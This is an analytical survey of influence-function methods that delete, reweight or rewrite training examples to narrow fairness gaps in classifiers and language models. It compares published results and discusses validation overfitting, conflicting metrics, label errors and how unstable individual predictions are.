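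These 28 pairs are not independent tests, because the four metrics on each dataset describe the same model and people. Some test sets are also small. All the logistic regression accuracies on the German credit data are multiples of 0.5%, as they would be with 200 test cases. If 50 of those 200 people belong to one age group and about 70% of each group get a positive decision, the gap between the two groups' rates has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

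For neural networks, the researchers calculated influence only for the last layer, and the reductions were smaller. All 28 gaps still narrowed, but only 10 fell by more than half, based on the published figures. The demographic parity gap on Adult fell from 0.193 to 0.173. Sattigeri and colleagues reduced it from 0.18 to 0.01 with Fair-IJ, which scores examples by their influence on that gap instead of on each group's loss.

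### Spreading the change over many examples

Wang, Wu and He (2024), in *FairIF*, change the weights of many examples instead of deleting a few. FairIF needs group labels only for a validation set. It first trains a model normally and calculates each training example's influence on two gaps, one in the true positive rate (the share of actual positives that the model recognises) and one in the true negative rate. It then finds weight changes ε that minimise

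(predicted gap in true positives)² + (predicted gap in true negatives)² + λ‖ε‖

where ‖ε‖ is the square root of the sum of squared weight changes. The final step retrains the model with these weights, which can be higher or lower than before. Setting the derivative to zero shows that each example's weight change is a combination of its two influence scores, with the same combination for every example. Examples with scores near zero keep almost their original weight, and the others change in proportion to their influence.

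Wang, Wu and He compared FairIF with Li and Liu's method on logistic regression. In the table, the equalised odds gap is the sum over both outcomes, twice the average they report.

| Dataset | Accuracy: original, Li and Liu, FairIF | Equalised odds gap: original, Li and Liu, FairIF |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 69.8%, 68.8%, 69.0% | 0.604, 0.538, 0.340 |
| German credit | 75.5%, 72.0%, 74.7% | 0.166, 0.112, 0.034 |
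| COMPAS | 68.1%, 67.3%, 67.5% | 0.366, 0.328, 0.312 |

Li and Liu reported good fairness with no loss of performance in most of their own experiments, but here their method lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 3.5 points. FairIF lost less accuracy on all three datasets, though it barely narrowed the gap on COMPAS. With a ResNet-18 image classifier on CelebA, FairIF reduced the gap in true positive rates from 0.498 to 0.315 and lowered accuracy by only 0.04 points.

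Equal true positive and true negative rates don't always give two groups equal accuracy. Suppose a model recognises 60% of positives and 90% of negatives in both groups. If 30% of one group and 20% of the other are positive, its accuracy is 81% for the first and 84% for the second. Wang, Wu and He argue that equal rates do lead to equal accuracy under the kinds of data bias they consider.

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver base their weights on Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it. Their method, FairShap, treats training examples as players. Let v(S) be the performance of a model trained only on the subset S. Example i's Shapley value is

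φᵢ = (1/N) Σ_S [v(S with i) − v(S)] / C(N − 1, |S|)

where the sum covers every subset S that doesn't include i, and C(N − 1, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. The formula averages the effect of adding an example to training sets of every size, whereas leave-one-out influence uses only the full set. This matters for copies. If ten identical records determine the result, removing one may change nothing, but each copy receives a tenth of the credit under Shapley values.

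FairShap estimates how much each training example helps the model correctly classify each case in a reference set. For each example, it then averages these contributions over the actual positives in each group and subtracts one group's average from the other's. Examples that help the disadvantaged group more receive higher weights.

There are too many subsets to evaluate directly, so Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver use an exact shortcut for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label a case by its nearest training examples. They call their method model-agnostic because it doesn't use the model that will later train on the weighted data. The weights therefore measure each example's value to a nearest-neighbour classifier, which may differ from its value to the final model.

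FairShap can use a small, balanced reference set to reweight a large, biased training set. In one test, an image classifier trained on a collection of faces recognised 90% of men but 64% of women in a separate, more balanced collection. When trained with weights calculated from a reference set drawn from the more balanced collection, it recognised 81% of men and 78% of women, and overall accuracy rose from 77.2% to 79.9%. Most images of women had positive values, and most images of men had values of zero or below. Much of the gain may therefore have come from giving women more weight as a group, but the experiment did not compare FairShap with equal weighting of the two groups.

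Ghosh, Sattigeri and colleagues (2023), in *Influence Based Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, offer perspectives that unify such weighting schemes, and suggest that these could lead to new ones. One simple way to compare the methods based on influence functions is to write the predicted fall in the gap as Σ δₙIₙ. They differ mainly in how they choose the weight changes δₙ:

| Method | How it chooses the changes | Resulting weights |
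|---|---|---|
| Fair-IJ | Takes the k highest scores | 0 for k examples, 1 for the rest |
| Li and Liu, IFFair-Diverse | Minimises the total weight removed | 0 or 1 for nearly all examples |
| IFFair-Uniform | Finds one weight for all selected examples | The same reduced weight for each |
| FairIF | Penalises the size of the changes | Changes in proportion to influence |

Smaller changes to each example should also make the predictions more accurate. In the two-group example, the weight changes with the smallest sum of squares close the gap exactly and alter no record's weight by more than 44%. Deleting records according to the linear estimate would overshoot and reverse the gap.

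### Why removing the least influential examples can also help

Wang, Wang and Liu seem to have found the opposite, but their influence scores measure something else. They removed the training examples with the smallest absolute scores, and on the Adult dataset they got the best balance between accuracy and fairness with only 20–40% of the data left. If bias comes from a few highly influential examples, removing the least influential ones should hardly affect it.

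They trained models with a fairness constraint, which is a penalty added to the ordinary loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λφ

Here φ is a smooth measure of the gap and λ is the weight of the penalty. For demographic parity, φ is the average of αᵢf(xᵢ), where f(xᵢ) is the model's output for example i. The factor αᵢ is +1 for the group that receives higher outputs and −1 for the other. Summed over the training set, an example's score is

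S(i) = (λη/N) αᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)·∇φ

where η is the size of a training step. A step that follows only the penalty lowers φ by about λη‖∇φ‖², and the scores of all the examples add up to exactly this amount. Each score is therefore the example's contribution to the narrowing of the gap by the penalty. The influence scores discussed so far measure how the example's own label changes the gap through the prediction loss.

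For demographic parity, the score doesn't depend on the label, so two people with the same features and group have the same score even if one repaid a loan and the other did not. In logistic regression, an ordinary influence score is the residual times the alignment. The score for the constraint has no residual, so it can't detect when an example is harmful because its label is wrong.

The sign of an example's score also matters, but the researchers ranked examples by absolute score, so they kept both those with large positive scores and those with large negative scores. They also kept the penalty during retraining. Removing low-scoring examples raises the average contribution of those that remain, which strengthens the penalty, much as increasing λ would. Suppose all scores are positive and the lowest 70% of examples account for 30% of the total. The remaining 30% of examples then account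 for 70%, so their average contribution is 2.3 times the original average.

The two findings are compatible. Deleting examples with high ordinary influence removes a source of the gap, while deleting examples with low scores for the constraint strengthens the penalty's effect. Wang, Wang and Liu also give a one-dimensional toy case in which the low-scoring examples lie around the decision boundary. Reducing their weight shifts the boundary and narrows the gap, but this shows only a tendency in one arrangement of the groups.

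In the main experiments, Wang, Wang and Liu compared pruning by their fairness score with removing random examples and with removing those that most affected the loss. On Adult, random removal left a large gap and reduced accuracy. Pruning by the fairness score kept accuracy similar to pruning by loss while more than 20% of the data remained, and it narrowed the gap much more once less than 40% remained, but the gap became large again below 10%. On a face dataset, the gap also narrowed as they removed more images. On online comments, the classifier stopped making informative predictions when less than 20% of the data remained.

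Overall, the trade-off was similar to that of existing methods that impose a fairness constraint. The researchers fixed the penalty weight at 1, so they did not test whether pruning works better than using a larger penalty on all the data.

Group size also affects the score, because the smooth measure φ doesn't divide each group's outputs by the size of the group. In the two-group example, every majority record would have nine times the score of every minority record, so pruning would delete the entire minority first. On Adult, the researchers avoided this by resampling the data to balance groups and labels before they began.

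### Rewriting examples in language models

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares deletion, reweighting and rewriting on the same influential examples. The researchers fine-tuned four language models with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters and studied whether the models declined to answer questions that have no reliable answer. They did not study group disparities, but their experiment directly tests whether influence scores identify useful places to intervene.

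The researchers wrote 300 questions that a model should decline to answer, and scored every fine-tuning example by its influence on the probability of the desired replies. They selected the 1,600 examples with the highest scores ("helpful") and the 1,600 with the lowest ("harmful"), each 2.5% of the data. They retrained each model after deleting the selected examples, doubling their weight, or replacing their answers with ones that either declined the question or attempted to answer it. For comparison, they made the same changes to randomly selected examples. All runs used the same order of training data.

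Deleting or doubling the selected examples had unstable effects, sometimes opposite to those predicted. Other weights produced no consistent pattern either. Rewriting the examples so that they declined to answer worked much better. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions that the models declined after this change.

| Model | Original data | Random examples | "Helpful" examples | "Harmful" examples |
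|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Rewriting influential examples was more effective than rewriting random ones in every case, though for Gemma3, rewriting the "harmful" examples had only a slight advantage. The models also declined some answerable questions more often, but their overall accuracy hardly changed.

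The earlier formula for logistic regression probably explains why rewriting examples does more than deleting them. Deleting an example with a residual of 0.02 changes the parameters only slightly, while reversing its label has 50 times the effect. Similarly, deleting an example that a language model has already learned well can have little effect, while rewriting it can have a large one. Rewriting influential examples also worked better than rewriting random ones. Since both groups were rewritten, the influence scores must also have identified questions closely connected to the behaviour.

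Luo and colleagues also tried other ways of selecting examples to rewrite, including TRAK, training loss, gradient size and a measure of how strongly the model represents a question as unanswerable. On the smallest model, influence functions had the strongest lasting effect. Ranking by absolute influence also worked well, which suggests that, for rewriting, how strongly an example influences the behaviour matters more than whether its original answer helped or harmed.

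The pattern was similar for refusals of unsafe requests in OLMo2-7B. On one set of harmful prompts, the original safety score was 0.792. Deleting the "harmful" examples and deleting the "helpful" ones both lowered it to 0.784, although the two deletions were predicted to have opposite effects. Rewriting the "helpful" examples as refusals raised the score to 0.880. But the rewriting also made the model refuse more harmless requests, and its score on a test of such requests fell from 0.516 to 0.252.

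The researchers' tests included BBQ, a benchmark of social bias in question answering. Scores stayed between 0.328 and 0.371 after all the interventions, compared with 0.368 before. The influence scores targeted refusals, so these results are weak evidence about whether rewriting could reduce bias if it were the target. Bias may also be harder to target. Luo and colleagues expect their method to work most naturally when it is clear what a better answer looks like. A better answer is easy to identify when the problem is a stereotypical pronoun, but harder when job references describe men and women differently in many small ways.

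### When is targeting better than balancing groups?

Plain group balancing gives the same weight to all examples with the same group and label. A standard version chooses weights that make group and label statistically independent, without changing the size of either group or the overall share of positives. It needs no influence scores. In the two-group example, it gives almost the same weights as the smallest influence-based changes:

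| Record | Weight from influence scores | Weight from group balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Minority positive | 1.44 | 1.45 |
| Minority negative | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Majority positive | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Majority negative | 1.02 | 1.01 |

Both sets of weights close the gap. Targeting adds nothing here because all records with the same group and label have the same influence.

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver found similar results on Adult. They trained a model made of many small decision trees on 50 random splits of the data and measured the gap in true positive rates.

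| Method | Accuracy and gap by sex | Accuracy and gap by race |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 80.3%, 0.451 | 80.3%, 0.164 |
| Group balancing | 79.0%, 0.002 | 80.3%, 0.010 |
| Li and Liu | 78.7%, 0.159 | 79.7%, 0.042 |
| FairShap | 79.0%, 0.002 | 80.2%, 0.009 |

Group balancing did as well as FairShap and better than Li and Liu's method. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Li and Liu, because they designed their method for models with smooth losses, such as logistic regression, not for decision trees.

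IFFair did better against another kind of balancing, which weights each example by the inverse frequency of its combination of group and label. The table shows Yang and colleagues' results for neural networks.

| Dataset | Demographic parity gap: original, balancing, IFFair | Accuracy: original, balancing, IFFair |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.193, 0.202, 0.173 | 84.2%, 80.3%, 84.1% |
| COMPAS | 0.160, 0.037, 0.084 | 62.0%, 59.2%, 61.7% |
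| Communities and Crime | 0.432, 0.320, 0.382 | 81.0%, 74.4%, 79.5% |
| Medical care | 0.116, 0.087, 0.071 | 85.2%, 78.5%, 85.2% |
| Law school | 0.039, 0.046, 0.029 | 90.6%, 77.1%, 90.7% |
| Bank marketing | 0.007, 0.013, 0.006 | 96.9%, 92.7%, 96.8% |
| German credit | 0.135, 0.253, 0.040 | 76.0%, 76.0%, 79.0% |

Over all four metrics, IFFair had the smaller gap in 17 of 28 pairs and balancing in 11. Balancing lowered accuracy by an average of 5.4 points, while IFFair did not lower it on average. But this kind of balancing gives all four combinations of group and label the same total weight, so positive examples make up half of each group's weight. That distorts the overall share of positives, especially when one label is rare, which probably explains much of the lost accuracy. The standard version of balancing keeps that share unchanged, so it would have been a harder test for IFFair.

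Targeting has a clearer advantage when the training data has no group labels, because ordinary balancing is then impossible. FairIF needs group labels only for the validation set. On CelebA, it gave more weight to men with blond or white hair and less to blond women, which partly rebalanced the groups without group labels for the training examples. Targeting can also help when examples with the same group and label differ greatly in influence. Jain and colleagues' results on MultiNLI are consistent with this, since D3M raised worst-group accuracy much more than balancing did.

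We can use the influence scores to estimate the possible advantage of individual weights over group weights before retraining. We replace each score with the average score of examples with the same group and label, sum the squares of these averages over all examples, and divide by the sum of the original squared scores. If the result is R, individual weights can produce the same predicted change as group weights with typical weight changes √R times as large. In the two-group example, R is 1, so there is no advantage. If R is 0.25, individual weights need changes half as large.

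This advantage is real only if the differences between individual scores are more than noise. Suppose R is 0.25, but all the variation within each combination of group and label is noise. Reweighting in proportion to the individual scores would produce about a quarter of the predicted change. Weights based on each combination's average score would produce nearly all of it, because averaging over hundreds of examples removes most of the noise. Retraining once with each set of weights would show which works better for a particular dataset.

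## Does removing these examples make a model fairer or only improve the score?

Removing influential examples can make a model fairer, but a smaller measured gap doesn't prove that it has. The gap may have narrowed only for the people in the validation set, or another gap may have widened. The model may also have become less accurate for the group the removal was supposed to help. To find out, we need to know what, if anything, was wrong with the removed examples and which people the model now treats differently.

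### Fitting the validation set

Waterbirds has only 133 validation images from its smallest group. If a model classifies 80% of them correctly, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so its accuracy on new images of the same kind could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 87%. Reducing the standard error to one point would take 1,600 images.

Choosing the best of several models makes the result look better than it is. Suppose ten models all have a true accuracy of 80% and make independent errors. On 133 images, the best will score about 85% on average. Models trained on nearly the same data make similar errors, so the exaggeration is usually smaller. But Sattigeri and colleagues chose from up to 280 combinations of settings, using the same validation set they used to calculate the influence scores.

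Influence scores can also overfit the validation set directly. If ten of the 133 birds happen to stand near a jetty, training images that help the model classify birds near jetties get favourable scores, even if few new images contain a jetty.

*Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* points out that Waterbirds has more images of the smallest group for validation than for training, 133 compared with 56. This helps a rival method that retrains the network's last layer on the validation images, which reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.0%, compared with 87.2% for D3M. Validation images that guide the choice of training examples are in effect training data too. Still, D3M raised worst-group accuracy by 29 points, far more than chance is likely to explain.

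Bhatt and colleagues reported their main results on the training data. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, removing 10% of the records reduced the equalised odds gap by almost 70% and accuracy by only 2%. They also ran experiments with validation and test data, but the COMPAS figures come from the training data, so they are weak evidence of how the model would treat new people.

### When one gap narrows and another widens

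Suppose 30% of one group and 20% of another would repay a loan, and a bank's model approves exactly those people. The demographic parity gap is 0.10 and the equalised odds gap is zero. The bank could close the demographic parity gap by approving 30% of the second group as well. It would then approve one in eight of that group's non-repayers and none of the first group's, so the equalised odds gap would rise to 0.125. The bank could also close the demographic parity gap by refusing a third of the first group's repayers, but this would leave nobody in the second group better off.

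Few studies of influence-based removal report several metrics for the same edited model. Sattigeri and colleagues made a separate edit for each metric, so their results don't show whether closing one gap widened another. They warn that a poorly chosen fairness criterion can have unwanted consequences.

IFFair did not widen any of the gaps that Yang and colleagues measured, but the balancing method they compared it with had mixed effects. The table shows some of their results for neural networks.

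| Dataset and gap | Original | Balancing | IFFair |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, positive decisions | 0.160 | 0.037 | 0.084 |
| COMPAS, error rate | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.011 |
| Adult, positive decisions | 0.193 | 0.202 | 0.173 |
| Adult, false positive rate | 0.113 | 0.004 | 0.067 |

On COMPAS, balancing nearly closed the gap in positive decisions but tripled the gap in error rates. On Adult, it almost eliminated the gap in false positives, but the gap in positive decisions grew slightly.

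IFFair may have avoided such conflicts partly because it made smaller changes. In the original networks, the gaps in positive decisions and false positives favoured the same group, so a modest shift towards the other group narrowed both. A larger shift could close one gap and reverse the other. A developer who pushed one gap all the way to zero might therefore still run into a conflict, even though none appeared in these experiments.

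Reporting more metrics makes conflicts easier to spot, but it also produces more chance results. *Same Model, Different People* (2026), a paper on the reproducibility of fairness audits, describes an approach by Cherian and Candès that treats an audit as many hypothesis tests and limits the error across all groups at once. Publishing each group's rates along with the difference also helps, because the difference alone doesn't show whether one group gained or the other lost.

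### Deleting accurate records and deleting mistakes

In the two-group example, deleting 334 minority negatives closed the gap. But if the original records were accurate, it also made the predictions for the minority worse, because the model now predicts that 30% of them will repay when only 20% will.

Now suppose that 100 of the 800 negative labels were mistakes and the minority's true repayment rate is also 30%. The same deletion then gives the right prediction. The training data, the influence scores and the measured gap are identical in both cases, so we can't use them to determine whether the deletion made the model more accurate. We need outside evidence about the records, such as the original loan files.

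Even when the mistakes are known, correcting the labels is better than deleting the records. Deleting only the 100 mislabelled records leaves 200 positives among 900, a rate of 22%, because it discards people who repaid. Correcting their labels gives the true rate of 30%.

An influential record may also be accurate but unusual. In the study by Bhatt and colleagues, the law students recorded as passing despite low test scores may really have passed. Deleting their records would teach the model that low scores predict failure more reliably than they do.

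Bhatt and colleagues removed the most influential 5% of the law school records. Most of the removed records belonged to women, and the resulting model performed poorly. When they selected records for diversity as well as influence, half of the first 5% belonged to women, close to women's share of the data. They acknowledge that deletion may be too harsh and suggest lowering the records' weights instead.

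Label errors are only one possible cause of a gap. Yao and Liu quote a list of causes from Meta that includes too little training data, missing features, a badly chosen target and measurement errors in the inputs. Deleting examples cannot supply a missing feature or replace a badly chosen target.

### Accurate records of unfair treatment

A record can be accurate and still reflect unfair treatment. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, they will arrest more of its residents for the same behaviour. Each arrest really happened, but the number of arrests is a poor measure of how much crime people committed. Whether such a record counts as faulty depends on what the model is supposed to predict. *Same Model, Different People* describes a similar view by Jacobs and Wallach, who treat fairness as a problem of measurement and say researchers have to check whether the recorded quantity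 represents the one they care about.

*Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments* (2021) takes the removal of such records to an extreme by training a classifier only on white offenders. Many would argue that overpolicing has inflated black offenders' prior records and their chances of being arrested after release. Training only on white offenders keeps these records out of the training data and makes the treatment of white offenders the standard for everyone. But the classifier can still produce racial disparities, because it assesses black offenders using information such as their prior records, which removing training examples doesn't change.

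The validation data can have the same problem. *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (2018) studies data that past decisions have filtered, such as a bank's repayment records, which cover only the people it approved. If the bank held one group to a higher standard, adjusting a model to look fair on these records still leaves that group at a disadvantage.

For example, suppose each of two groups contains 100 people who would repay. In the past, the bank approved 90 of them in the first group but only the strongest 50 in the second. A new model approves 80% of the recorded repayers in both groups, so the measured gap is zero. If it also refuses all the repayers the bank refused, it approves 72 of the 100 in the first group and 40 in the second. Deleting training examples until the measured gap closes would not reveal this difference.

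The case for removing accurate records is that a model shouldn't have to reproduce the effects of past discrimination. If discrimination made people poorer and therefore less likely to repay, an accurate prediction carries that disadvantage forward. An institution may reasonably decide to approve more people from a group even if this lowers accuracy.

The argument against deleting these examples is that it hides a policy choice in the training data without undoing the disadvantage. A borrower who gets a loan because the model overestimates their ability to repay may end up worse off. If the bank wants to approve more people from one group, it can openly change its approval rule, where the law allows, and keep the records that show how often the loans fail. I find this argument stronger when the records measure what they are supposed to measure, and weaker when the outcome depends on biased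 treatment, as arrests can.

### What happens to individuals

Two models can have the same gap and still disagree about many people. Black and Fredrikson (2021), in *Leave-one-out Unfairness*, measured how often one person's outcome depends on whether another person is in the training data. For a person x, they define leave-one-out unfairness as

LUF(x) = max | P(x gets outcome k, all examples) − P(x gets outcome k, all examples except i) |

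where the maximum covers every training example i and every outcome k. If training involves no randomness, the value is 1 when removing some example changes the person's outcome, and 0 otherwise.

The researchers trained a neural network on each of several datasets, then retrained it from the same starting parameters without one randomly chosen example. They repeated this for 100 examples, or 50 for a model that decides whether two photographs show the same face. The outcome changed at least once for about 7% of the people in German credit data, 10% in Adult and 77% of the cases in the face data. These figures would probably be higher if they had tested every training example.

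In one case from Adult, removing the record of a 39-year-old man who worked in the service industry changed 603 predictions, about 2% of the dataset. One was for a 51-year-old self-employed woman with a degree, who had no obvious connection to him. The original network had predicted with 87% confidence that she earned more than $50,000, and the network trained without his record predicted that she didn't.

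This is consistent with the finding that single examples usually have little effect on a group gap. If 300 people gain a positive decision and 300 similar people lose one, the group rates stay the same. Black and Fredrikson also found that changing the random seed affected a similar share of people, so much of the effect may come from the general instability of training rather than anything special about the removed person. Linear models were much more stable on most datasets, and the predictions that changed were mostly close to 50%.

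Differential privacy limits leave-one-out unfairness, which is how much removing any one training example can change the probability of a person's outcome. Black and Fredrikson proved that it keeps this change below e^ε − 1 + δ, where lower values of ε and δ mean stricter privacy. With ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, the probability can change by at most about 0.11. The guarantee weakens quickly when a developer removes many examples at once.

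Later research usually calls this problem predictive multiplicity, meaning that equally good models give the same person different predictions. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found it in medical AI, where small variations in training changed predictions for individual patients even though the models' overall performance was statistically indistinguishable. In *Observational Multiplicity*, George, Needell and Ustun (2025) measured how much predictions could change if the training labels had come out differently, and found the effect is often larger for certain groups. A model could therefore approve two groups at the same rate but make less stable decisions about one of them.

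Choices about a few records can also change how many cases models disagree on. In *Data as a Lever*, Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi (2025) collected models whose training loss was below a fixed threshold and measured the share of test cases on which at least two of them disagreed. In an income dataset, that share ranged from 14% to 24% depending on how they filled in missing values.

Ganesh and colleagues also found that models tend to disagree more when the training data makes the classes easier to separate, because more models then meet the threshold. Deleting badly predicted examples lowers the average loss, so it could have the same effect. A developer who deletes them to narrow a group gap might make individual decisions more arbitrary, although the researchers did not test this kind of deletion.

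Disagreement between models isn't always harmful. Ganesh and colleagues describe an argument by Gur-Arieh and Lee that consistency matters most for factual questions or when there is only one decision-maker. When several lenders make value judgements, differences between their models give someone refused by one lender a chance with another.

Retraining without these examples can change more decisions than narrowing the gap requires. Narrowing a gap by 5 percentage points between two groups of 1,000 people can take as few as 50 changed decisions. If retraining also changes 5% of all 2,000 decisions arbitrarily, that affects another 100 people. A developer could see how many changes are due to the deletion by comparing them with the changes from retraining on the full data with a new random seed.

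### Deliberate manipulation

Anyone who can alter a few training examples may be able to widen a gap on purpose. One planted point did this in a toy example by Bhatt and colleagues, but their dataset had only six points, so it doesn't show how many a real dataset would need. Planted examples can also be more extreme than any genuine record, so the earlier limits on the effect of removing examples don't apply to them. Wang and colleagues note that attackers can use influence functions to make planted data more harmful.

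A developer might manipulate the data to make a model look fairer than it is. *Same Model, Different People* describes research in which one model got very different fairness scores depending on design and evaluation choices, which would let someone pick a flattering result. A developer could similarly delete training examples until the model gets the desired score on a known test. An outside auditor can make this harder by keeping the test cases secret and asking for the original training data and a list of every record removed.
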